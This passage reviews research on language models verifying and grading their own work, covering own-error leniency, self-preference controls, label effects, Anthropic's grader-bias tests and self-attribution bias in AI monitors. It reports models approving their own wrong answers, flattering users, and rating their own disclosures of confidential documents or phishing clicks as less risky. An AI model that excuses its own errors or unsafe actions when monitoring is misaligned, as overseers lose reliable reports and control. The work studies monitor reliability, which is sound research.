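| Gemma-4 | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 |

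MedGemma has the highest odds ratio but only the second-smallest excess on wrong answers. The two measures come from different samples. The odds ratios also hold the question fixed, which usually makes them larger than a ratio computed from overall rates.

The verifiers also favoured their own right answers, by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 17.6 points for wrong ones. Jin and colleagues conclude from the difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) that a general preference for one's own output cannot fully explain own-error dependence. The evidence that verifiers are more lenient towards their own errors than their own right answers depends heavily on Gemma-4, which has a difference of 26 points. The other five models average about 3, and Phi-4's difference is in the opposite direction, though within its margin of error. There is good evidence, however, that verifiers accept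 their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

Neither experiment identifies the cause. A verifier might recognise its own style, or it might accept an answer because it would have given the same one. In the audit, models usually repeated the error when they solved the question again without seeing their first answer, which fits the second explanation.

### When the verdict becomes feedback

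Jin and colleagues also built a feedback loop in which the same model generated and verified answers. At each turn, the model judged the current answer in a fresh context, and its verdict and explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt. They ran the loop for up to five turns, starting from 200 answers for each model and dataset.

Of the answers that started wrong, 66.9% to 96.0% ended wrong with the verifier's approval, depending on the dataset, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a related run on two of the datasets, five of the six models lost accuracy, and Qwen3-VL lost 17.2 points.

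Over the five turns, 87.7% of the initially wrong cases received at least one false approval. That figure can only rise with more checks, so the final outcomes are more informative.

Some errors would probably have remained without any feedback, since the same model made every attempt. The prompt's wording may also have lowered accuracy, because the model is asked for "a corrected answer" even when the verdict quoted in the prompt is favourable. But the verdicts contributed too, since average accuracy held at 41.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced only the verification step with a more selective one. Better verdicts prevented the decline but brought almost no net improvement.

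### Do the results extend beyond small medical models?

The VeriMap models are small, at roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and medical images are hard for them. Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples from medical and general image benchmarks and found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. They do not claim that the medical content causes the gap, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. Still, the 71.0% figure is a poor estimate for a model checking its answers about everyday photographs, let alone text.

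*Beyond Consensus* provides evidence from larger commercial models on a task without images. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated programming feedback written by all 14, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of them. The models confirmed nearly all the valid feedback but missed most of the invalid items, which is the pattern described earlier and the "agreeableness bias" of the paper's title. Each model rated mostly other models' work, so leniency towards its own output can explain little of this.

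Overall accuracy hides the bias because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. A judge that confirmed 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it would be right only about 82% of the time because it confirmed just 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Gemini was no better than the typical judge at telling valid feedback from invalid. Both sets of rates give a *d*′ of about 1.1, so Gemini mainly applied a stricter threshold.

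All 14 judges approved the same 26% of the invalid items. If each judge had missed 75% of the invalid items independently, all 14 would have missed the same item less than 2% of the time. The judges therefore tended to miss the same items, even though they came from several companies.

An earlier study, *Judging the Judges* (2024), estimated leniency differently, by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise answers "correct" with probability *P*+. A *P*+ above 0.5 means that a judge leans towards approval when it fails to apply the criteria properly. Most judges were well above that level, including Llama 2 70B at 0.99 and Mistral 7B at 0.87. Under the study's assumptions, the false acceptance rate is (1 − *P*c) × *P*+, or about 34% for Llama 2 and 26% for Mistral. JudgeLM-7B was an exception, with a *P*+ of 0.19 and a false acceptance rate of about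 6%.

### Stronger models and olympiad proofs

Stronger models can do much better, even on difficult material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, most of them proofs. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, marking a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By that standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout.

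The three models and 26 other verifiers then judged the solutions. The table gives the three models' rates for the work of all three generators combined, with GPT-4.1 for comparison. The values of *d*′ and the threshold *c* follow from the rates for steps.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 6.3% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
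| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 41.1% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 79.7% | 1.0 | −1.6 |

GPT-5 accepted about one wrong step in five and one flawed solution in sixteen. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished right steps from wrong ones almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but accepted far more wrong steps because its threshold was much more lenient. GPT-4.1 leaned towards acceptance about as strongly as it had on the hotel reviews. The weaker prompted verifiers approved nearly every step, right or wrong.

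The rates for whole solutions somewhat overstate how well the verifiers find errors, because a single flagged step is enough to reject a solution, even if it's the wrong step. When asked in a different prompt to find the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it in 62.7% of the flawed solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 in 26.0%.

Pandit and colleagues tested some verifiers at several reasoning settings, and longer reasoning helped. They scored each verifier by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected, which is low if either share is low. The open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6 with longer reasoning. A majority vote over up to 16 short attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain.

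Only some of these verdicts are self-verification, so Pandit and colleagues also compared them by generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models', which is consistent with own-error dependence. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, which suggests that they were harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three verifiers, including Claude itself. VeriMap's regression separates such differences between generators from leniency towards oneself. Without a similar adjustment, the olympiad results neither confirm nor rule out own-error dependence in stronger models.

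Pandit and colleagues also found that, for most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But this is an easy test to pass, because a verifier that approves every step will judge exactly as many steps correctly as the generator wrote correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones, which it can do while still approving most of the errors.

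The three generators date from 2025 and newer models now outperform them, so these rates probably overstate how often the best current models would accept errors on problems of this difficulty. The rates may be less informative about newer models on harder problems, where errors can again be difficult to spot.

### A Gemini model grades the Gemini family

A model's leniency may also depend on what it is judging. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to prompts that invited flattery, agreement with false claims or approval of bad conduct. The primary judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight, so it judged its own responses as well as those of related models. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and for truthfulness. Keough compared some of the scores with human ratings and found average differences of +0.45 for sycophancy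 and −0.51 for truthfulness.

In his reading, these figures show that the judge rated the responses both more sycophantic and more truthful than people did. The opposite signs are consistent with this, because each difference is the judge's score minus the human score, and a higher score is worse on both scales. A 5 for truthfulness means that the response invented facts or agreed with the user's error.

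The human ratings give little support to Keough's suggestion that models can detect social tone better than they can assess their own accuracy. The 236 ratings cover only 73 responses, which Keough selected because the judge's repeated votes on them disagreed. The five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person, and they agreed poorly on how sycophantic a response was. Nobody checked the responses against an outside source, so the judge may have been too lenient about truthfulness or the raters too harsh.

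The result for sycophancy has better support. DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, scored 582 of the responses, and the Gemini judge's sycophancy scores were on average 0.34 points higher than DeepSeek's. At least on this measure, the Gemini judge showed no sign of favouring its own model family.

The audit also found that a response could pass even when the same judge rated it as sycophantic. Keough derived the pass-or-fail verdict from the judge's score for whether a response refused or challenged the user's request. The judge gave 1,658 responses (18.8% of the total) a sycophancy score of at least 3 out of 5, yet they passed. In one case, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary, and the judge gave the response a 5 for sycophancy. It still passed because the request contained nothing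 harmful to refuse. Three other judges, two of them from other companies, showed a similar split between the two scores on a sample of 1,200 responses. A stricter threshold on the refusal score would not have solved the problem, since that score did not measure sycophancy.

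## When a model rates its own answers higher, is that bias or good judgement?

A model may rate its own answers higher because it is biased, but also because they are better, as a strong model's answers often are. If a model's answer is better in 90% of comparisons, an accurate judge will choose it 90% of the time. To find a bias, researchers have to know how good the answers are, or hold quality constant while changing who wrote them or who the judge believes wrote them.

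### Recognition and familiarity

Two papers from 2024 treated self-preference as a bias and proposed different causes. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied models that judged news summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This correlation suggests that recognition causes the preference, but doesn't prove it.

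Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text that the judge finds easy to predict. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* successive pieces of a text, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A model that gave every piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that predicted every piece with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Models write by choosing pieces to which they assign a high probability, so their own text tends to have a low perplexity for them. If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favour its own text without identifying the author, and it will favour another model's text just as much if that text is equally predictable.

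Summaries have no answer key, however, so when a model rates its own summaries higher, it is hard to tell whether it overrates them or writes better ones.

### Questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters served as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

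Models that did better on a task were also more accurate judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were usually justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own, its answer was the right one 97% of the time in maths, 84% in multiple-choice questions and 85% in programming.

These percentages are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look, because a strong model that always chose its own answer would also score highly. The better test is how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. The table shows this for four of the judges.

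| Judge | Maths | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Stronger models make fewer errors but tended to favour those errors more, especially in maths and the multiple-choice questions, with exceptions such as Llama 3.3 70B in maths. The highest figure, 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, is fragile because it is an average that gives each of the seven opponents equal weight. The model preferred its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

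Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. In maths, Qwen2.5-14B preferred its own wrong answer in 59.5% of cases when it gave only a verdict and in 27.0% when it reasoned step by step first. Models trained to reason at greater length usually had even lower rates. Llama 3.1 8B improved much less on the multiple-choice questions, from 48.1% to 41.2% with step-by-step reasoning and to 40.2% with a long-reasoning version. The long-reasoning models were trained separately and judged their own answers, so they differed from the other judges in the errors they reviewed as well as in how much they reasoned.

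Chen and colleagues interpret the strong models' behaviour as overconfidence. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are often hard, so it may struggle to judge anyone's answers to them.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

That possibility is the starting point of Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They take a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, and record the probability with which the judge nevertheless votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same reference answer, and record the probability again. The second comparison contains no answer by the judge, so it measures how often the judge makes this kind of mistake in general. Self-preference is the difference:

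surplus = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer).

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including Panickssery's and Chen's, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results. The column for other models' answers is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for others' inferior answers | Surplus in points | Questions |
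|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but in the control it voted for other models' wrong answers just as often, so the result is not evidence of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. The remaining tenth or so may be real bias.

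That average matches the mean of the relative reductions in the 50 experiments that did not involve news summaries, and those reductions varied widely. Some exceeded 100%, meaning that the judge favoured other models' inferior answers over its own. These results offset others in which much of the effect remained. About half of all the experiments still showed a statistically significant surplus. The surplus was often largest in big models, so Chen's finding about stronger models partly holds, though the evidence comes from as few as 20 questions for Qwen2.5-72B on maths.

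The original evidence for self-recognition held up less well when the news summary test was re-run. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both voted for other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, using a prompt the researchers had tuned against a small set of human judgements, so these results depend on GPT-5's judgements. Even so, they do not support the idea that the two models recognised and favoured their own work.

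Attributing the mistakes to uncertainty is partly an interpretation. The judge's votes were about as uncertain for its own answers as for another model's, which fits the idea that hard questions cause the mistakes. But a judge could also vote for a wrong answer, whether its own or another model's, because it confidently believes the same falsehood. The control subtracts these errors too, because it tests only whether authorship matters. Roytburg and colleagues checked a version in which the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and found similar but less precise results.

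With the control, step-by-step reasoning reduced the surplus in some cases but increased it in Qwen models and in the multiple-choice questions overall. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose measure counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer. Reasoning can make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general without making it any less biased towards its own.

### Story ideas with no writing style

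Even two equally wrong answers differ in wording, and the judge may respond to that. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. They asked each model to choose the 20 most useful for writing a single story, and ran the task 30 times per model. The models didn't write any stories, so the 300 selections differ only in which sentences they contain.

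The selections still contain some evidence of which model made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the correct model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

In a blind experiment, all ten models rated each of the 300 selections three times. They scored originality, coherence, whether the elements depend on one another ("dimensionality") and whether the story would be worth telling ("tellability"), each from 1 to 7. Seven models rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own significantly lower.

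Kimi had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, yet nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for how severe each judge is and how good each model's selections are. Self-preference was +0.181 points with all ten judges, but +0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores on every scale. Such a judge can appear to favour itself without doing so, because it gives its own selections the same score as everything else even when other judges consider them weak and the regression predicts a lower score.

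The exclusion greatly affects the estimate, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect differ between them. The average remained +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes zero. The standard deviation of the effect between judges was 0.41 points. There is no good evidence that these models share a tendency to favour their own selections, but even if the average effect is near zero, individual judges may still favour or disfavour their own.

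### The effect of being told

The other experiment tested whether judges rate work differently when told whose it is. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind experiment. The judge then rated every selection separately, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false. No prompt named a model, which rules out an effect of reputation.

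| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by 0.43 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. The shift ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

A gap between labels could mean that judges inflate their own work, mark down the work of others, or both. Comparing the labelled scores with the blind scores can show which. The last two columns of the table below show how far each judge's average moved from its blind scores under each label. The other column gives the unadjusted gap from the blind experiment.

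| Judge | Blind gap, own minus others' | Change when labelled own | Change when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
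| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Six of them both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek only raised scores for their supposed own work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for others' supposed work. The small Qwen model in the last row had rated its own selections far below others' when it didn't know whose they were, yet it reacted to the labels more strongly than any other judge.

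Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models and reworded by Claude Haiku 4.5 to even out their style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the label does not make a judge more generous on every criterion. Neither experiment had right answers to check against, and it is unknown whether a label shifts verdicts as much when a judge can verify an answer.

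Familiarity cannot explain the label effect, because the judge reads the same selection under both labels. Chae and colleagues also take the blind result as evidence against familiarity, since each judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That inference is weaker, because Wataoka and colleagues' hypothesis is about how predictable the text is to the judge. Every sentence in this experiment came from a common list, which removed most of the differences in predictability that the hypothesis relies on.

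Recognition fits the results better, but only loosely. If the judges could not tell which selections were theirs, they could not favour them in the blind experiment, but could once the selections were labelled. However, Chae and colleagues did not ask the judges to identify their own selections, and they present this explanation as speculation.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude as a grader

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a practical reason to measure the label effect, because it uses Claude models to grade other Claude models' behaviour in its safety evaluations. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

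Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the test in most detail. A grader reads records of an AI agent at work and scores each one from 0 to 10 for how safely the agent behaved. Some records contain unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. The prompt attributes the same record either to Claude or to another company's leading model. A smaller Claude model, which was not one of the graders tested, produced all the records. Anthropic varies whether the grader reasons before scoring and whether it is told that it is Claude.

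In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported measurable favouritism in Claude Haiku 4.5, especially when the prompt reminded the model that it was Claude. The effect was below 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 showed a small but significant bias of at most 0.4 points, and Opus 4.8 showed none that Anthropic could measure. Mythos 5.1 again showed a clear bias, of 0.1 points, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1. The bias has not declined steadily as the models improved.

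Chae and colleagues and Anthropic both tested Opus 4.7, and their results roughly agree. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the model's scores differed by 0.30 points between the labels, or 5% of the 1-to-7 range. The largest difference in Anthropic's test was 4% of the scale. Both figures are averages, so they do not show how often a label would turn a failing score into a passing one.

The September card calls the effect "self-recognition bias", but the prompt states who the author is, so the grader does not need to recognise anything. The test therefore cannot detect a preference for a familiar way of reasoning. This limitation matters for one of Anthropic's own evaluations, in which Opus 4.7 graded how well four Claude models followed the company's published principles for Claude. Opus 4.8 was best or statistically tied for best on all 15 measures. Favouritism towards Claude in general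 could not easily explain that lead, because it would have raised all four models' scores, but a preference for models that reason as the grader does could. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but does not consider the grader's bias a large factor, citing its label test as support.

### What is left after the controls

Much of models' tendency to rate their own answers higher is good judgement, or at least coincides with it, because strong models often do give better answers. Much of the rest is poor judgement unrelated to authorship. But models also vote for their own wrong answers more often than these factors explain, most of all in some of the bigger models, and their scores shift when a prompt states whose work they are judging.

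VeriMap's odds ratios for own errors point to a larger surplus than most of Roytburg and colleagues' experiments do, although both compare a judge's own errors with other models'. The format may explain the difference. VeriMap gave its verifiers one answer at a time, whereas Roytburg and colleagues always paired the wrong answer with a better one, which can help a judge detect its mistake. Self-verification usually involves a single answer, as in VeriMap.

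Whether to rely on self-verification depends on how often the judge picks a wrong answer, not on how much of that is self-preference, because the user receives the wrong answer either way. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong multiple-choice answers with an average probability of 62%. It would have voted for another model's wrong answers 43% of the time, so only 19 points count as self-preference. Without that preference, it would still choose the wrong answer on more than four in ten of these questions.

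## Does a model judge an answer differently when it sits in its own turn?

In the label experiments, the prompt stated who wrote the answer. In everyday use, the main sign of authorship is the answer's position in the conversation. The model answers, and the user or a program then asks in the same chat whether the answer is right. The answer's position can affect the verdict more than a label does.

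A model receives a chat as one continuous text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains how messages are converted into that text. A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for the developer's standing instructions. A template joins the messages and inserts markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. To get a reply, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues the text from there.

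This procedure does not check who wrote a message. A developer can put another model's words, or a deliberate error, in the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there, a technique known as prefilling. They can also copy the model's real answer into a user's message. Researchers can therefore present the same words as the model's own or as someone else's without stating who wrote them.

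### Rating code and actions in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this freedom to test models that monitor their own work. They compared three formats:

- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the work stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
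- In a fresh context, the work stands in a user's message, together with the request for a rating.

They count ten models but list eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the code correctness task, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, then rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale. The software's own tests determined which patches worked.

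The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Adding two points to every rating doesn't change the AUROC, because the patches stay in the same order. A fall in AUROC therefore means that the judge has become worse at telling working patches from faulty ones, not just more generous.

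| Format | AUROC, model's own patches | AUROC, another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The judge put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and faulty patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 in the same turn. If the ratings of working and faulty patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, *d*′ is √2 × *z*(AUROC). By this formula, *d*′ falls from about 3.3 in a fresh context to 2.0 in the previous-turn format and 1.7 in the same turn. The ratings of the two groups moved closer together because those of faulty patches rose more than those of working patches.

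Khullar and colleagues describe the comparison with another model's patches in two incompatible ways. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code for comparison, but according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the monitor in both cases. If the caption is right, Claude may just be better at judging code. If the text is right, the other model's faulty patches may have been easier to spot. Neither problem affects the table's middle column, which compares formats for a model's own patches, but it is unclear which model those figures describe.

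Another task used only patches with a known security weakness, so every approval was an error. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied they had written it.

The remaining main tasks involved actions on a computer. In a simulated company, models could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real disclosure a risk score of 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the same disclosure appeared in the model's own turn. Such reversals were rare, but the opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. An earlier workshop version, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller average effect for phishing. After a prompt forced models to click a phishing link, they rated the click 20% less risky than when judging it in isolation.

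### Fixed examples can hide the bias

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches and one another's, either in a fresh context or as the assistant's previous turn. Placing a patch in the previous turn raised its rating mainly when the rater had written it, and often made no difference when another model had. The gap is therefore unlikely to arise just because the fresh-context prompt leads to harsher ratings, since that would lower the ratings of other models' patches too.

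Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. In the code correctness task, the same-turn monitor would have scored an AUROC of 0.99 on such a set, but it scored only 0.89 on its own patches. A developer who used the fixed examples to choose the rating at which to block a patch would let through more faulty patches than expected.

The effect can also appear with fixed examples. Khullar and colleagues used 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and found meaningful shifts toward leniency. On fixed essays about ethical questions, however, seven of ten models were harsher on average when the format implied that they had written the essay. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74.

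In the comments on *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the researchers report that models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context, when nothing in the format implied authorship. That seems to conflict with VeriMap, where verifiers accepted their own errors more readily in fresh contexts. But the patch comparison averages ratings across faulty and working patches, while VeriMap's effect was largest, on average, for wrong answers. VeriMap also tested much smaller models on questions that were hard for them.

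When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, the bias did not change consistently, though it weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. They suggest that a long stretch of new reasoning can weaken the bias by making the conversation less like the one in which the model produced the work.

### How a model could tell

For the bias to be strongest on a model's own output, something in that output has to affect the model differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a difference in how confidently models predict what comes next. They measured this with entropy:

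*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where each *p* is the probability of one possible next piece of text. A model that is certain of the next piece has an entropy of 0, and one that is torn evenly between two has an entropy of 0.69.

Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy when it read its own responses than when it read four other models' responses to the same prompts. Putting the text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, and the gap between Llama's own text and the other models' text was largest there. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was absent in the base version of Llama and essentially absent in chat models of about 2 billion parameters.

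The turn a message sits in can also affect a model's internal states, even when the text is identical. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same messages in the assistant's, user's and system's turns of 25 open models. In 13 of the models, the internal states for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also report which messages were theirs. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others.

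Li, Li and colleagues tested whether the internal trace caused these reports by editing the states of six of the models that could make them. When they replaced a few components of the assistant's version with those from the user's version, the models stopped claiming the messages as their own. The edits did not affect the models' ability to do arithmetic or recall a number from the message.

A model's own words and its own turn each make a measurable difference. This fits the finding that self-attribution bias is strongest when a model's own words sit in its own turn, but the evidence is only suggestive because neither of these experiments asked a model to judge whether an answer was right. By this measure, the turn had no detectable effect on 12 of the 25 models, so it may also affect some verifiers much less than others.

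### Is stated authorship weak or reliable?

Khullar and colleagues also showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context, with prompts that attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale across these attributions. The ratings shifted much more when the model's own patch appeared in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that explicit labels have little effect, whereas Chae and colleagues found a clear and repeatable effect.

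The effect sizes differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured is about 0.7 points for story selections and 0.2 for research proposals. A spread of up to 0.5 points falls between these two values. An effect of that size is small compared with the effect of the turn, but an experiment with thousands of ratings can easily distinguish it from zero.

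The remaining difference may come from the tasks. A label can sway the judge more when the question is whether a story is worth telling than when it is whether a patch contains a security hole. A label such as "your own answer" will rarely turn a confident rejection into an approval, but it can decide a borderline case.

### Errors that models correct only for someone else

A lenient rating does not show whether the model missed the error or saw it and gave it too little weight. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examines the related question of whether a model that leaves an error uncorrected lacks the knowledge to correct it.

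Tsui places the same wrong answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. In the first version, the user asks for 1 + 1, the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the second, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model leaves the error alone in its own turn but corrects it in the user's. Since the model can correct the error in the user's turn, missing knowledge cannot explain why it fails to do so in its own.

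The self-correction blind spot expresses the difference as a share:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 20% when it is in its own has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training, using 286 trivial questions, 1,313 maths solutions with inserted mistakes and 448 solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

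Appending the word "Wait" to the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer despite the error in their own turn.

| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model, without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
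| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have had what they needed to find the right answer. But every answer in these datasets contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which a verifier must also avoid.

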